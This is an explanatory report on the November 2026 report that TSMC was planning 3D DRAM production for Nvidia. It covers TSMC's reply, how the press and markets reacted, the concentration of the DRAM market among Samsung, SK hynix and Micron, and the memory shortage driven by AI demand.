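# What a TSMC Entry into 3D DRAM Would Mean for Samsung, SK hynix and Micron

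## What was reported about TSMC and 3D DRAM, and what TSMC answered

On 6 November 2026 The Information, an American technology news site, reported that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) had begun planning to make 3D DRAM, an advanced type of memory chip, at the request of its largest customer, Nvidia. TSMC is the world's largest chipmaker and manufactures the processors that Nvidia designs for artificial intelligence. The memory those processors need comes from other companies, chiefly Samsung Electronics and SK hynix in South Korea and Micron Technology in the United States. These three are the largest producers of DRAM, the working memory of computers. By the following day TSMC had answered that its business is making logic chips under contract and that it intends to stick to that business.

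The report attracted attention because memory is scarce and expensive. If TSMC made memory in volume, it might weaken the hold of Samsung, SK hynix and Micron on the market and reduce Nvidia's dependence on them. Whether either would happen depends on technology, money and time, and on exactly what TSMC is reportedly planning, which is less clear than the headlines suggested.

### Logic, memory and foundries

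Chipmakers build chips by the hundred on thin silicon discs called wafers, in factories called fabs. Logic chips, such as a laptop's central processor or the graphics processors Nvidia sells for training and running AI models, do the computing. Memory chips store the data that logic chips work on. The two need different manufacturing processes. Makers of logic chips want fast transistors and dense wiring between them, while makers of memory want to fit as many identical storage cells as possible onto each wafer at the lowest cost per bit, so experience with one only partly carries over to the other.

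TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by its customers. Nvidia and Apple, which own no large chip factories, send their designs to TSMC and sell the finished products under their own names. Samsung's memory division, SK hynix and Micron design their own memory, make it in their own fabs and sell it themselves. The difference between "foundry", which describes a way of doing business, and "logic", which describes a kind of product, matters for reading TSMC's answer.

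DRAM stands for dynamic random-access memory. Each cell consists of a transistor and a tiny capacitor, which holds one bit as the presence or absence of charge. The charge leaks, so the chip has to read and rewrite every cell many times a second, and it loses its data when the power goes off. In a conventional DRAM chip, the cells lie side by side in a single layer.

AI processors work through data faster than ordinary memory modules can deliver it. The industry addresses this with high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. The manufacturer thins finished DRAM chips, stacks them and connects them with vertical wires through the silicon. A logic chip at the bottom of the stack, called the base die, handles communication between the layers of memory and the processor. The stack sits right beside the processor in one unit, and the short distance leaves room for thousands of parallel connections. Joining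 chips this closely is called advanced packaging, and TSMC does it for Nvidia using memory from the three DRAM producers.

Europa Press' *TSMC estudia fabricar chips de memoria avanzada DRAM 3D impulsado por Nvidia* (2026) defines 3D DRAM as DRAM whose cells lie in several vertical layers instead of one, so that a chip holds more data without covering more area. HBM instead stacks several chips, each with a single layer of cells. Press accounts tend to describe both as "stacked vertically", which makes them easy to confuse.

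A chip with layered cells could be used in an HBM stack, so 3D DRAM and HBM are not rivals either. This is probably what Parekh (2026) means in *AI*, an issue of a newsletter on the AI industry, by calling 3D DRAM the next generation of the memory beside every AI processor. That memory is now HBM, whose chips have a single layer of cells. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron are all developing 3D DRAM as well, but Parekh notes that volume production could still take years. Nvidia has therefore reportedly asked TSMC for a product that none of its current suppliers yet makes in quantity.

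### The report and its two sources

The original article, Liu's *TSMC Weighs Making Advanced Memory Chips to Capture More AI Spending*, attributes its account to two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter. Europa Press describes them as sources connected with TSMC, but "direct knowledge" does not establish that. Where they work matters because an engineer at TSMC, a buyer at Nvidia and an equipment supplier would each see a different part of such a project and might have different reasons to talk about it.

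Newspapers in Taiwan, Hong Kong, Spain and Italy repeated the story within days. These reports don't independently confirm it, because they all trace back to the same two people.

Liu's wording places the project at an early stage. TSMC "is considering" an expansion into advanced memory, and it "recently started drawing up plans" for 3D DRAM. Drawing up plans takes work and approval, but it is far less than a decision to build. Large manufacturers study many products that they never make, and TSMC would find it hard to refuse at least a study if a customer as important as Nvidia asked for one. Notarianni (2026), in *La fame di memoria di Nvidia potrebbe cambiare anche TSMC*, an article for the Italian site Macitynet, likewise says that the report concerns assessments and industrial hypotheses, and that no factory is under construction.

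The most specific detail reported is that Hsu Kuo-chin leads the plan, according to *台積電將進軍先進記憶體戰場？* (張, 2026), a summary of the report for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. Hsu is a TSMC vice-president who oversees advanced packaging. Parekh recounts that he ran Micron's operations in Taiwan before joining TSMC.

Hsu's career makes the story more plausible but does not prove it. As a former head of Micron's Taiwanese operations, he would be an obvious choice if TSMC wanted someone to examine memory production. His current job in packaging is harder to interpret, because packaging joins finished chips, while 3D DRAM in these reports means building cells inside one chip, which is done in a fab. Putting a packaging executive in charge could mean that TSMC is thinking mainly about how the new memory would connect to Nvidia's processors, or only that Hsu was the senior manager who knew DRAM.

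The sources said TSMC could build new memory fabs or buy an existing plant and convert it, as Micron did with a Taiwanese fab earlier in 2026. TSMC does not appear to have chosen between these options. *台積電據報考慮拓展先進記憶體晶片生產*, a summary in the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報財經新聞), states that it is unknown when TSMC would start production or how it would obtain the facilities.

The press accounts also gave no production volume or investment figure. Without a volume, nobody can tell whether the reported plan is for a pilot line for one Nvidia product, which would hardly change the market, or for a fourth large DRAM supplier, which would take many thousands of wafers a month. An investment figure would help settle this, because a new memory fab costs far more than a development programme.

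Liu gives the motive as the memory shortage caused by the AI boom, which has driven up prices and sent both Nvidia and Apple looking for more supply. The shortage explains why Nvidia would ask for more memory, but it explains less well why the request would be for 3D DRAM, which is years from volume production and so can't relieve a shortage in 2026 or 2027. If the report is right, Nvidia is either preparing for a shortage that lasts into the next decade or wants something besides extra supply, such as denser memory that it can tailor to its own processors.

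### TSMC's answer

On the morning of 7 November in Taiwan, 張 wrote that TSMC and Nvidia had not yet answered questions from Reuters. TSMC then gave a statement to the American computing site Tom's Hardware, which published it the same day in *TSMC denies exploring 3D DRAM at Nvidia's request*. A spokesperson said the company "focuses on our core business at all times, which is dedicated IC foundry", where IC means integrated circuit, or chip. The spokesperson described TSMC's mission, now and for years ahead, as being "the trusted technology and capacity provider of the global logic IC industry".

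Tom's Hardware took this as a denial and put the word in its headline. According to the article, TSMC describes itself as a foundry for logic chips alone and plans to remain one, which "essentially means a denial of the report". DRAM is not logic, so TSMC's focus on the logic industry "at all times" and its intention to serve that industry for years to come imply that it has no plans to make memory.

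Parekh, by contrast, described TSMC's response as "Not a denial." He reports that TSMC also said it does not comment on rumours. If so, its statements about its core business cannot easily be read as a comment on this rumour.

TSMC's wording favours Parekh on the narrow point. In the two sentences it gave to Tom's Hardware, TSMC did not mention memory, Nvidia or any plan, and it did not call the report false. A spokesperson who wanted to deny the report could have done so in one sentence. The sentence about the mission is also a stock description that TSMC used long before anyone asked about 3D DRAM. And a company can focus on its core business while a small team studies something else.

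The first sentence also leaves room for TSMC to make memory for other companies. A "dedicated IC foundry" makes chips to other companies' designs, and a memory chip is an integrated circuit too. If Nvidia designed a 3D DRAM chip and paid TSMC to manufacture it, TSMC would still be acting as a foundry. Only the word "logic" in the second sentence could rule this out, but it describes the industry TSMC wants to serve, and Nvidia belongs to that industry because it designs processors.

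Sources disagree on whether TSMC has made memory before. Parekh writes that the company made standard memory chips from the 1990s into the late 2000s and reported revenue from memory until 2008, after which it concentrated entirely on logic. But Notarianni states that TSMC has never produced memory cells directly. Parekh's account is more specific. If it is correct, a foundry business can also make memory, and TSMC's present focus on logic is a choice it made within the past two decades and could revise.

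Still, Tom's Hardware has a point about the general meaning of the statement. TSMC could have let investors and customers think it was considering memory, but it talked about logic instead. Companies seldom confirm early plans, so the missing denial is weak evidence that the plans exist. Taking back a public commitment to logic "for years to come" soon after making it would do TSMC some harm, so a large and imminent move into DRAM is less likely. The commitment has little bearing on a study that might lead to a product in the 2030s.

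Other outlets took positions between these two readings. TechNode's *TSMC reaffirms logic foundry focus after report on 3D DRAM plans* (2026) reported both the plan and the reply without deciding between them. Notarianni thought the statement made a direct entry into DRAM seem considerably less likely, but added that it does not clarify whether TSMC had done the preliminary studies. Notarianni's reading is the most exact. Both accounts can be true, because the two sources described TSMC's internal work and the spokesperson described what kind of company it is.

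TSMC's position had not changed by 9 November. In *TSMC reaffirms foundry focus after report of 3D DRAM plans for Nvidia*, Hsiao (2026) wrote for the trade newspaper DIGITIMES that the company had "pushed back" on the report and remained focused on contract chipmaking.

On 4 June 2026, five months before the 3D DRAM report and with memory prices soaring, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said that he envied memory makers their 80 per cent gross margins (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product), according to *魏哲家：台積電要永續經營 不會像記憶體廠突然漲價* (2026), from Taiwan's Central News Agency (CNA). But he said TSMC was a reliable company that wanted to stay in business for the long term, and it would not suddenly quadruple its prices as memory makers had. Wei was talking about prices and not about what TSMC might manufacture, so his remark doesn't establish whether TSMC would make 3D DRAM.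 It does show that he had noticed the profits in memory and regarded steady prices as part of what TSMC offers its customers.

Steady prices from a manufacturer it already trusts would give Nvidia a good reason to make the request the two sources describe. In its statement, TSMC neither confirmed nor denied that Nvidia had made one. It also didn't say who would design the memory, who would pay for the fab or whose brand the chips would carry. If Nvidia owned the design and bought the whole output, TSMC would be extending its usual service to a new kind of chip. If TSMC sold its own 3D DRAM to any buyer, it would compete directly with Samsung, SK hynix and Micron and abandon the business model its spokesperson had just restated.

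## How newspapers, analysts and investors read the report

Between 6 and 9 November 2026, newspapers and analysts wrote mostly about whether Samsung, SK hynix and Micron would lose control of the DRAM market, whether Nvidia would depend on them less, and how soon anything could change. They largely passed over the question of who would design and own the memory. Korean newspapers were the most worried about the three companies losing control of the market, while specialists in Taiwan doubted that TSMC would make DRAM on a large scale any time soon. The two groups disagree less than the headlines suggest, because the Korean newspapers mostly considered what would follow if TSMC succeeded, while the specialists in Taiwan considered what it was likely to do next.

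### Whether the three producers would lose their hold

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron supply most DRAM, so buyers have little choice. A new seller would matter most to South Korea, home to Samsung and SK hynix. 서 (2026) called the reported plan a new variable in the global memory market in *엔비디아가 부른 TSMC 'D램 개발'…삼성·SK '메모리 3강' 흔드나*, an article of 9 November for the Korean news agency Newspim. 서 also asked in the headline whether the plan would shake the "big three" of memory. Later that day, 김 (2026) predicted fiercer competition if TSMC entered the market, in *美매체 “TSMC, D램 제조 사업 진출 검토”* for the newspaper Segye Ilbo.

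Saying that TSMC would increase competition is a weaker claim than saying it would disrupt a market dominated by Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, because any new producer adds some competition. The three companies would lose their dominance only if TSMC made a lot of memory and sold it widely.

On 7 November, the Seoul Economic Daily explained how TSMC could hurt the Korean producers, according to 張's summary for Newtalk, *三星、SK海力士壓力大 韓媒：台積電進軍記憶體恐整碗端走AI晶片供應業務* (2026). If TSMC made memory as well as Nvidia's processors, it could handle everything from the processor to the finished package. Its customers could then buy memory and foundry services from a single supplier, which would weaken the Korean companies in price negotiations. The newspaper expected this pressure in the medium to long term.

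Buying from a single supplier has advantages, because it can design the memory and the processor's connections together and can't blame another company when a finished package fails. But Samsung already makes memory, runs a foundry and packages chips, and it has stayed far behind TSMC as a foundry. Customers evidently care more about how good each part is than about buying all the parts in one place. Even with the convenience of a single supplier, TSMC's 3D DRAM would have to be roughly as good and as cheap as what the incumbents sell by then.

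The boldest headline in Europe appeared in Poland's Spider's Web, where Maciej Gajewski's *Nowy gracz na rynku RAM. Wchodzi prosto na teren gigantów* (7 November 2026) announces a new player in the memory market who is walking straight onto the giants' ground. Gajewski is much more careful in the text, where he writes that nobody has approved an investment worth tens of billions of dollars and that TSMC may never enter the market. He finds it significant that TSMC is considering the move at all, because the division between companies that make processors and companies that make memory used to look settled.

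Parekh, writing in the United States on 8 November, sees more competition for TSMC, listing two Chinese companies, CXMT and YMTC, as rivals alongside Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. Of the two, only CXMT makes DRAM in his account, while YMTC is growing in flash, the memory that keeps data when the power is off. CXMT's rise still adds a DRAM competitor to the three established companies, and if it keeps growing, it could weaken their dominance before TSMC makes any memory chips. Parekh also compares the plan with Intel's decision some forty years ago to leave memory for processors, and suggests that TSMC may now be doing the reverse.

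The best reasons to doubt that TSMC would compete directly with the incumbents come from Liu Pei-chen, who directs the industry database of the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research. 吳 (2026), in *傳台積電布局3D DRAM 專家：應會以共同開發或驗證為主*, a report for Taiwan's Central News Agency, quotes Liu on 7 November as saying the plan is plausible but faces large obstacles. Memory production requires very heavy investment, and its profit margins are very different from those of contract logic chipmaking. Making memory could also damage TSMC's working relationship with SK hynix and other packaging partners.

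The point about margins is weaker in 2026 than usual because the shortage has made memory extremely profitable. But a fab that opens years from now will depend on the margins at that time. Tom's Hardware warned on 7 November that memory would be a new business for TSMC but one "prone to cyclical risks". Memory makers tend to expand together when prices are high, and prices fall once the new fabs start producing. A newcomer that decides to build during a shortage may finish just as the shortage ends.

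The point about SK hynix is harder to answer. TSMC can't package an AI processor without HBM, and for the coming years it will have to get that HBM from the companies it would be challenging.

### What Nvidia would gain

Some writers thought Nvidia simply wanted more memory. *英伟达寻求破解存储瓶颈 台积电据悉考虑布局3D DRAM* (2026), which the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 took from the news service Cailian Press, presents the plan as Nvidia's attempt to break a memory bottleneck that is holding back AI infrastructure. Gajewski compares the situation to fitting a car with ever larger engines without enlarging the fuel tank. Notarianni writes that Nvidia has a practical need for extra capacity, because too little memory can delay complete AI systems.

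Liu Pei-chen put more weight on where the memory comes from. Supply from the Korean producers is tight and their prices are high, so Nvidia is looking hard for capacity outside Korea. The request for 3D DRAM fits a search for a different supplier better than a need for more memory alone. A company might accept a wait of several years to get a different supplier, but if it only wanted more memory, it would do better to help its existing suppliers expand, since they already have working processes.

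Korea can't be the whole explanation, though. 吳 refers to three large Korean producers, but there are only two. Micron is American and has fabs in Taiwan, so Nvidia already has a supplier outside Korea. If Nvidia wants another, the reason may be that Micron can't supply enough, or that Nvidia wants more control over the design than any memory maker will give it.

In the Seoul Economic Daily's scenario, Nvidia would have one more source of memory, but it would rely on TSMC for the processor, the packaging and part of the memory. 張 uses a Taiwanese idiom in the headline to warn that TSMC could take "the whole bowl" of AI chip supply. The same newspaper article can therefore support both the view that Nvidia would escape its memory suppliers and the view that it would become more dependent overall.

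TSMC is also becoming more involved in memory without making memory cells. According to Notarianni, Nvidia has reportedly asked Samsung, SK hynix and Micron to use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, one of its most advanced, for the base die of NVHBM, the customised HBM Nvidia is developing for its own processors. The subheading of the Tom's Hardware article raises the question of whether TSMC needs to make DRAM to profit from it. If TSMC makes the base die and packages the stack, it earns money from each unit of HBM while the three producers carry the cost and risk of the memory fabs. Nvidia would gain some influence over how its memory works but would still need the same three companies to supply the cells.

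### How soon anything could change

The articles largely agree on timing. Tom's Hardware, like Parekh, thought 3D DRAM was still years from the market. The Seoul Economic Daily was concerned but thought the Korean producers were unlikely to lose their position in the short term. Engineers still have to solve problems in stacking cells, and stable mass production with enough working chips per wafer could take several years. Hsiao reported on 9 November that industry figures in Taiwan had told DIGITIMES a large-scale entry into DRAM looked unlikely in the near term.

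Liu Pei-chen said TSMC might in the meantime develop the technology jointly with others or test a special-purpose version, without becoming a mass producer of standard memory. That would fit the early planning that The Information's sources described. Joint development would also change what the plan means for Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. They are the supposed targets of TSMC's entry, but they also know the most about DRAM, so one of them could end up making the cells while TSMC supplied the logic and packaging.

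The Seoul Economic Daily and the Taiwanese analyst Liu Pei-chen both saw short-term obstacles for TSMC, but different ones. The newspaper expected technology to hold TSMC back, because Samsung and SK hynix have long experience in DRAM and are working on 3D DRAM themselves. Liu thought TSMC's patents on vertical structures and advanced packaging gave it a natural route into stacked memory, and that cost, margins and partnerships were the greater obstacles.

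This disagreement affects what to expect later. By the Korean newspaper's reasoning, the danger grows with time, because technical obstacles should shrink as 3D DRAM matures. Nvidia could remove the financial obstacle at once, for example by paying for a fab or promising to buy its output. Nvidia would find it much harder to keep SK hynix friendly towards a new competitor.

Because of the long wait, the plan offers ordinary buyers little help. In *TSMC erwägt laut The Information, Speicherchips zu fertigen*, published by the German site Dr. Web within hours of the report, Seyfferth (2026) promised to explain what the report meant for memory prices. The plan could affect prices soon only if it led producers or buyers to change their investment plans or the terms of long-term contracts.

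### Differences in what the writers knew

Some of the differences come from missing information. Dr. Web, Cailian Press and Spider's Web published early, without TSMC's statement that it intends to stay a foundry for logic chips. Europa Press also left the statement out, although it had been public for two days when the site Notimérica carried the article on the evening of 9 November. The article first says that TSMC is "weighing" a move into memory, but later says that it "intends" to make 3D DRAM and compete with Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. A reader in Spain would have thought the plan firmer than would a reader of Macitynet in Italy, where Notarianni presented the report and the statement together.

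Writers also had reasons for caution other than TSMC's statement, however. The Central News Agency's interview with Liu Pei-chen does not mention it, and Gajewski, who had not seen it, stressed how uncertain everything was. Both based their doubts on what the original report left out and on what they knew of the industry. Their doubts are more useful because they do not depend on how one reads a few lines from TSMC's press office.

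The Korean articles also differ about the product and TSMC's past. The report was about 3D DRAM, which both Spider's Web and 張 are careful to distinguish from HBM, but 이데일리's *TSMC, HBM 이웃 되나…"첨단 메모리 직접 생산 검토"* (2026), published in the Korean business daily Edaily on 8 November, asks in its headline whether TSMC will become a neighbour in HBM. This makes the threat sound close, because SK hynix and Samsung earn money from Nvidia in HBM today. 서 notes that TSMC mass-produced ordinary DRAM about thirty years ago, while 張's summary of the Seoul Economic Daily describes memory as a field that TSMC has not yet entered. A return to memory sounds more feasible than a first attempt, though chips from the 1990s have little in common with 3D DRAM.

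### What share prices did

Parekh writes that TSMC's shares rose on the news, but he gives no figure. Chip shares were already recovering from a steep fall when the report appeared, so the rise may have been partly due to that recovery.

Chip shares fell sharply before the report came out on the evening of Friday 6 November, Taipei time, so the fall cannot have been a reaction to it. On Thursday, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index of chip companies listed in the United States lost 12.25 per cent. Micron closed at $656.39, down 17.46 per cent, and Nvidia fell just over 9 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Shares Drop 17.5% as Chip and Storage Stocks Retreat* (2026). TSMC's American shares lost 10.78 per cent, in a slump that Newtalk connected with the Democrats' large win in the US midterm elections. When the Taipei exchange opened on Friday morning, TSMC briefly fell by the daily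 limit.

The recovery also began too early to be a response to The Information's report. At 4 a.m. in New York on Friday, when pre-market trading began, TSMC was up 5.69 per cent and Micron 6.44 per cent, according to *美股盘前：AI硬件股集体反弹 闪迪涨近8% 半导体设备股涨幅居前* (2026), in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. AMD, a processor designer with no part in the story, was also up 5.69 per cent. Two hours later, *大反弹！美股AI芯片存储股盘前集体回血* (2026), a market report by 财闻 on the Chinese portal Sina, linked the rebound to easing worries about data centres in Texas and renewed optimism about memory. *台积电考虑制造先进内存芯片以吸引更多AI投入* (2026), a Chinese news flash from 钛媒体, relayed The Information's report at 9:06 a.m. New York time, five hours after the rebound began and shortly before regular trading opened.

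Micron's share price gives a rough check on the report's effect. Garza (2026), in *Micron Technology (NASDAQ:MU) Shares Up 6.3%*, gives $690.00 as the last close before Monday 9 November, which implies a gain of about 5.1 per cent on Friday. The shares had traded at about $699 at 4 a.m. that Friday, so they fell by a little over 1 per cent between then and the close. Some investors may have sold because of TSMC, but early trading is thin and a 1 per cent change meant very little that week.

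Economists who want to isolate the effect of a piece of news subtract the movement they would have expected anyway:

abnormal return = actual return − (β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly a share usually moves with the market. On 5 November Micron fell about 1.4 times as far as the chip index. At the same ratio, a rise of about 3.6 per cent in the index would account for Micron's entire gain on Friday. One day of data is too little to estimate β properly, but the calculation shows that the general recovery could easily hide any effect of the report.

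Even a clean measurement of the share-price reaction would be hard to interpret, because the report contained good and bad news for Micron. It suggested that Micron could face a strong competitor in several years. It also suggested that Nvidia expects the memory shortage to last so long that it is asking TSMC, which makes its processors, for help, and a long shortage is good for Micron's profits. A rise in the share price could mean that investors disbelieved the report, or that they believed it and cared more about the shortage than about the competition.

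Micron's shares rose another 6.3 per cent on Monday, after TSMC had restated its commitment to logic chips. That statement should have reassured Micron's shareholders, but the shares had already risen by about as much early on Friday, before the report appeared, so Monday's gain may simply have been part of the same recovery. Investors in Seoul and Taipei, where most trading in Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC takes place, had their first chance to react on Monday. By then both the report and TSMC's reply were out, so we can't tell from prices there how much investors reacted to each.

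EconoTimes' *Micron’s Five-Session Gain Reaches 16% as Nvidia Loses 11%* (2026) reported that by the morning of 13 November Micron was up 16 per cent over five sessions and Nvidia was down 11 per cent. If investors had concluded that Nvidia would soon depend less on its memory suppliers, one would expect the opposite. The price moves suggest that investors saw no immediate danger to Micron, but the evidence is weak because Nvidia was due to publish its results the following Tuesday and other news affected both companies.

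Share prices continued to move sharply each day without any new information about TSMC and memory. During trading on 17 November, TSMC was down 4.06 per cent, Micron 5.47 per cent and SK hynix's American shares 2.54 per cent, according to 每日经济新闻. Micron's loss that morning was slightly larger than its gain on the day of the report.

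## How three companies hold the DRAM market and why memory is short

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron took 87 per cent of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce estimates. It put total revenue at $192.6 billion, up 24.5 per cent from the previous quarter, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Counterpoint Research arrived at similar shares for the three companies. By its count, CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, had 9 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier, according to 박's *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (2026).

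The ranking is different in HBM, where SK hynix led with half of second-quarter revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026).

| Producer | DRAM revenue, Q3 2026, TrendForce | DRAM share, Q3 2026, TrendForce | DRAM share, Q3 2026, Counterpoint | HBM share, Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | $72.8 billion | 37.8% | 38% | 33% |
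| SK hynix | $55.3 billion | 28.7% | 29% | 50% |
| Micron | $39.8 billion | 20.6% | 21% | 18% |
| CXMT | no figure | no figure | 9% | no figure |

The HBM shares add up to 101 per cent because of rounding. Parekh ranks CXMT fourth in HBM, but its share must still be small, since three companies account for practically all the revenue.

Economists measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. It runs from near zero, for a market with countless small sellers, to 10,000 for a monopoly. With Counterpoint's DRAM shares:

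38² + 29² + 21² + 9² = 1,444 + 841 + 441 + 81 = 2,807

The remaining 3 per cent of the market adds at most 9 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800 points. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized producers that would make a market equally concentrated. That number is 3.6 for DRAM and 2.6 for HBM, which has an index of about 3,900.

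The producers still compete despite the high index. Samsung's share of HBM revenue rose from 21 to 33 per cent between the first and second quarters, and it may since have passed SK hynix. Bernstein, an American investment firm, used Korean export statistics to estimate third-quarter HBM sales of $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). Bernstein's growth rates imply that the two companies were already almost level in the second quarter, when Counterpoint had SK hynix far ahead, so some of the apparent overtaking may come from comparing two methods. Either way, customers have switched between the same three suppliers, and no fourth has gained.

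### What keeps other companies out

A DRAM maker has to spend billions before it sells a chip. Samsung planned to invest 76.8 trillion won, about $57 billion, in its chip division in 2026, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*. That sum also covers Samsung's foundry, but spending on this scale is typical. Micron said on its earnings call that it expected to invest about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 financial year alone (鲍, 2026, *美光电话会*).

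Buying an existing plant is cheaper than building one, but it mainly saves time, because the production machines cost far more than the building that houses them. In January 2026 Micron signed a letter of intent to buy a fab site at Tongluo in Taiwan from PSMC, a smaller chipmaker, for $1.8 billion, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*.

Money doesn't buy a working process. The capacitor in a modern DRAM cell is a cylinder many times taller than it is wide, and a wafer holds trillions of them. Engineers bring down the number of faulty chips through years of small corrections, most of which they never publish. The result shows in the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work:

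cost per working chip = cost of the finished wafer ÷ (chips per wafer × yield)

If an established producer has a yield of 90 per cent and a newcomer 50 per cent, each working chip costs the newcomer 1.8 times as much. In an ordinary year, the established producer spends 70 cents to make a dollar's worth of memory, so the newcomer would spend $1.26 and its losses would be ruinous. At the prices of autumn 2026, the established producer spends about 13 cents and the newcomer would spend about 23, so both would make large profits. Low yield is therefore a smaller barrier to entry while the shortage lasts.

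Patents also make it hard to enter the market. The established producers have built up large portfolios over decades and license them to one another, while a newcomer has little to trade. CXMT, founded in 2016, partly solved this by acquiring technical documents and patent licences that went back to Qimonda, a failed German DRAM maker. In 2018 the United States accused Fujian Jinhua, another Chinese company, of stealing Micron's trade secrets and cut it off from American equipment, which halted its plans. A US court acquitted the company in 2024, but by then it had lost more than five years.

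Gluts have also reduced the number of DRAM producers. Most of the cost of a DRAM chip is the fab, which the owner has already paid for. When supply exceeds demand, each producer therefore does better to keep its fab running as long as the price covers materials, power and wages. Because they all do this, prices can stay below full cost for a year or more, and the companies with the highest costs and least cash run out of money first. Qimonda, once among the largest producers, filed for insolvency in January 2009 after prices collapsed. Elpida, which combined the DRAM businesses of several Japanese electronics companies, followed in February 2012, and Micron bought it the next year. Gluts still hurt the remaining producers, and Samsung's chip division lost almost 15 trillion won in 2023.

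The producers have also broken the law to avoid low prices. US prosecutors found that several of them had fixed DRAM prices between about 1999 and 2002. Samsung paid $300 million in fines and Hynix, now SK hynix, paid $185 million, while Micron avoided a fine by cooperating. In 2010 the European Commission fined nine producers a total of €331 million for price fixing in the same period. In 2018 American buyers accused Samsung, SK hynix and Micron of jointly holding back supply, but the courts dismissed the case because similar decisions by competitors do not by themselves prove an agreement. With only three large producers, each can watch the other two and slow its own expansion without an agreement.

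Small companies such as Nanya, Winbond and PSMC make older types of DRAM that the three large producers are abandoning. Nanya's revenue grew by 59.9 per cent in the third quarter, according to Evertiq. PSMC also makes DRAM under contract for other companies, so foundry production of DRAM already exists, though on old processes and at a very small scale.

### How AI made memory scarce

In March 2026, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), by analysts at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, traced the shortage to HBM, which takes roughly three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM. The analysts expected the ratio to approach four with HBM4, which went into volume production in 2026, and to rise further with its successor, HBM4E.

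In stacked memory, the vertical wires and thousands of connections take up area that could otherwise hold memory cells. Stacking also wastes good chips, because one bad layer can spoil a whole stack. If a producer attached each of twelve layers successfully 99 times in 100, only about 89 stacks in 100 would work. Samsung told analysts on 29 October that HBM4E and HBM5 will have larger chips and many more layers of metal wiring than their predecessors, according to *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수* (권, 2026).

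Suppose, then, that a producer moves 10,000 wafers a month from ordinary DRAM to HBM, and that an ordinary wafer yields 2,500 gigabytes of working memory, a round figure chosen for the example. With W for the number of wafers, b for the memory on an ordinary wafer and r for the HBM ratio:

ordinary DRAM lost = W × b = 10,000 × 2,500 = 25 million gigabytes a month

HBM gained = W × b ÷ r = 8.3 million gigabytes if r = 3, or 6.25 million if r = 4

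Total output falls by 16.7 million gigabytes a month in the first case and by 18.75 million in the second, although the fab is as busy as before. The lost ordinary memory could have supplied almost 1.6 million laptops with 16 gigabytes each. At the ratio of four, the HBM gained can supply about 22,000 of Nvidia's Rubin processors, which carry 288 gigabytes each.

One such move reduces world DRAM output by only about half a per cent, but producers have made many of them. HBM accounts for almost 9 per cent of world demand for DRAM bits in 2026, calculated from figures given by Chiam and colleagues. If an HBM bit takes three times as much wafer area as a bit of other DRAM, making those bits takes more than a fifth of all DRAM wafers.

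AI has also raised demand for ordinary DRAM. Software agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, need more work from the central processors that run alongside AI processors in data centres. Counterpoint found that cloud AI systems now have two graphics processors for each central processor, down from four, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Each central processor also needs more memory. Nvidia's Vera central processor has 1,536 gigabytes in the company's newest server racks, three times as much as its predecessor.

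HBM and ordinary DRAM now compete for the same wafers, and producers don't always favor HBM. HBM has to sell for three or four times as much per bit to bring in the same revenue per wafer. Chiam and colleagues found in March that ordinary DRAM had become about as profitable as HBM sold under earlier contracts, or more so, and expected HBM buyers to have to pay more. Soon afterward, SK hynix moved some of its capacity to server and low-power DRAM when customer approval of its HBM4 took longer than planned, according to a TrendForce analysis that 권 cites. Micron has since agreed on much higher HBM prices for 2027.

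Buyers have started to economise too. SK hynix told analysts that some customers want stacks of eight chips instead of twelve (권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*). With 24 chips, a customer can have three stacks of eight instead of two of twelve and so equip more processors, though each stack holds less memory.

Building more fabs would ease the shortage only after producers put up the buildings, fit out the cleanrooms (the dust-free halls where the machines stand), install and adjust the machines, and raise the yield. Samsung told analysts that it expects industry-wide investment to rise sharply in 2027, but that the increase would add little to the number of bits produced in 2028.

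### Prices, profits and sold-out years

The boom has come much more from higher prices than from higher volume. Third-quarter DRAM revenue was almost five times its level a year earlier, while bit shipments grew only about 4 per cent, according to Counterpoint figures reported by 凤凰网. The average price reached $1.90 per gigabit, or about $15 per gigabyte. If the 4 per cent is growth since the second quarter, the average price rose by about a fifth in three months.

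Large customers buy memory at contract prices, which they negotiate with the producers for a quarter or longer. In September, TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26* (2026) projected that the quarterly rise in contract prices for conventional DRAM (all DRAM except HBM) would slow to 13–18 per cent. For the fourth quarter, TrendForce expects a rise of 10–15 per cent, or 15–20 per cent with HBM included, as Evertiq reports. TrendForce says the rise is slowing because price ceilings in long-term agreements now cover nearly half of the volume that customers buy, and because makers of PCs and smartphones can't absorb much higher prices.

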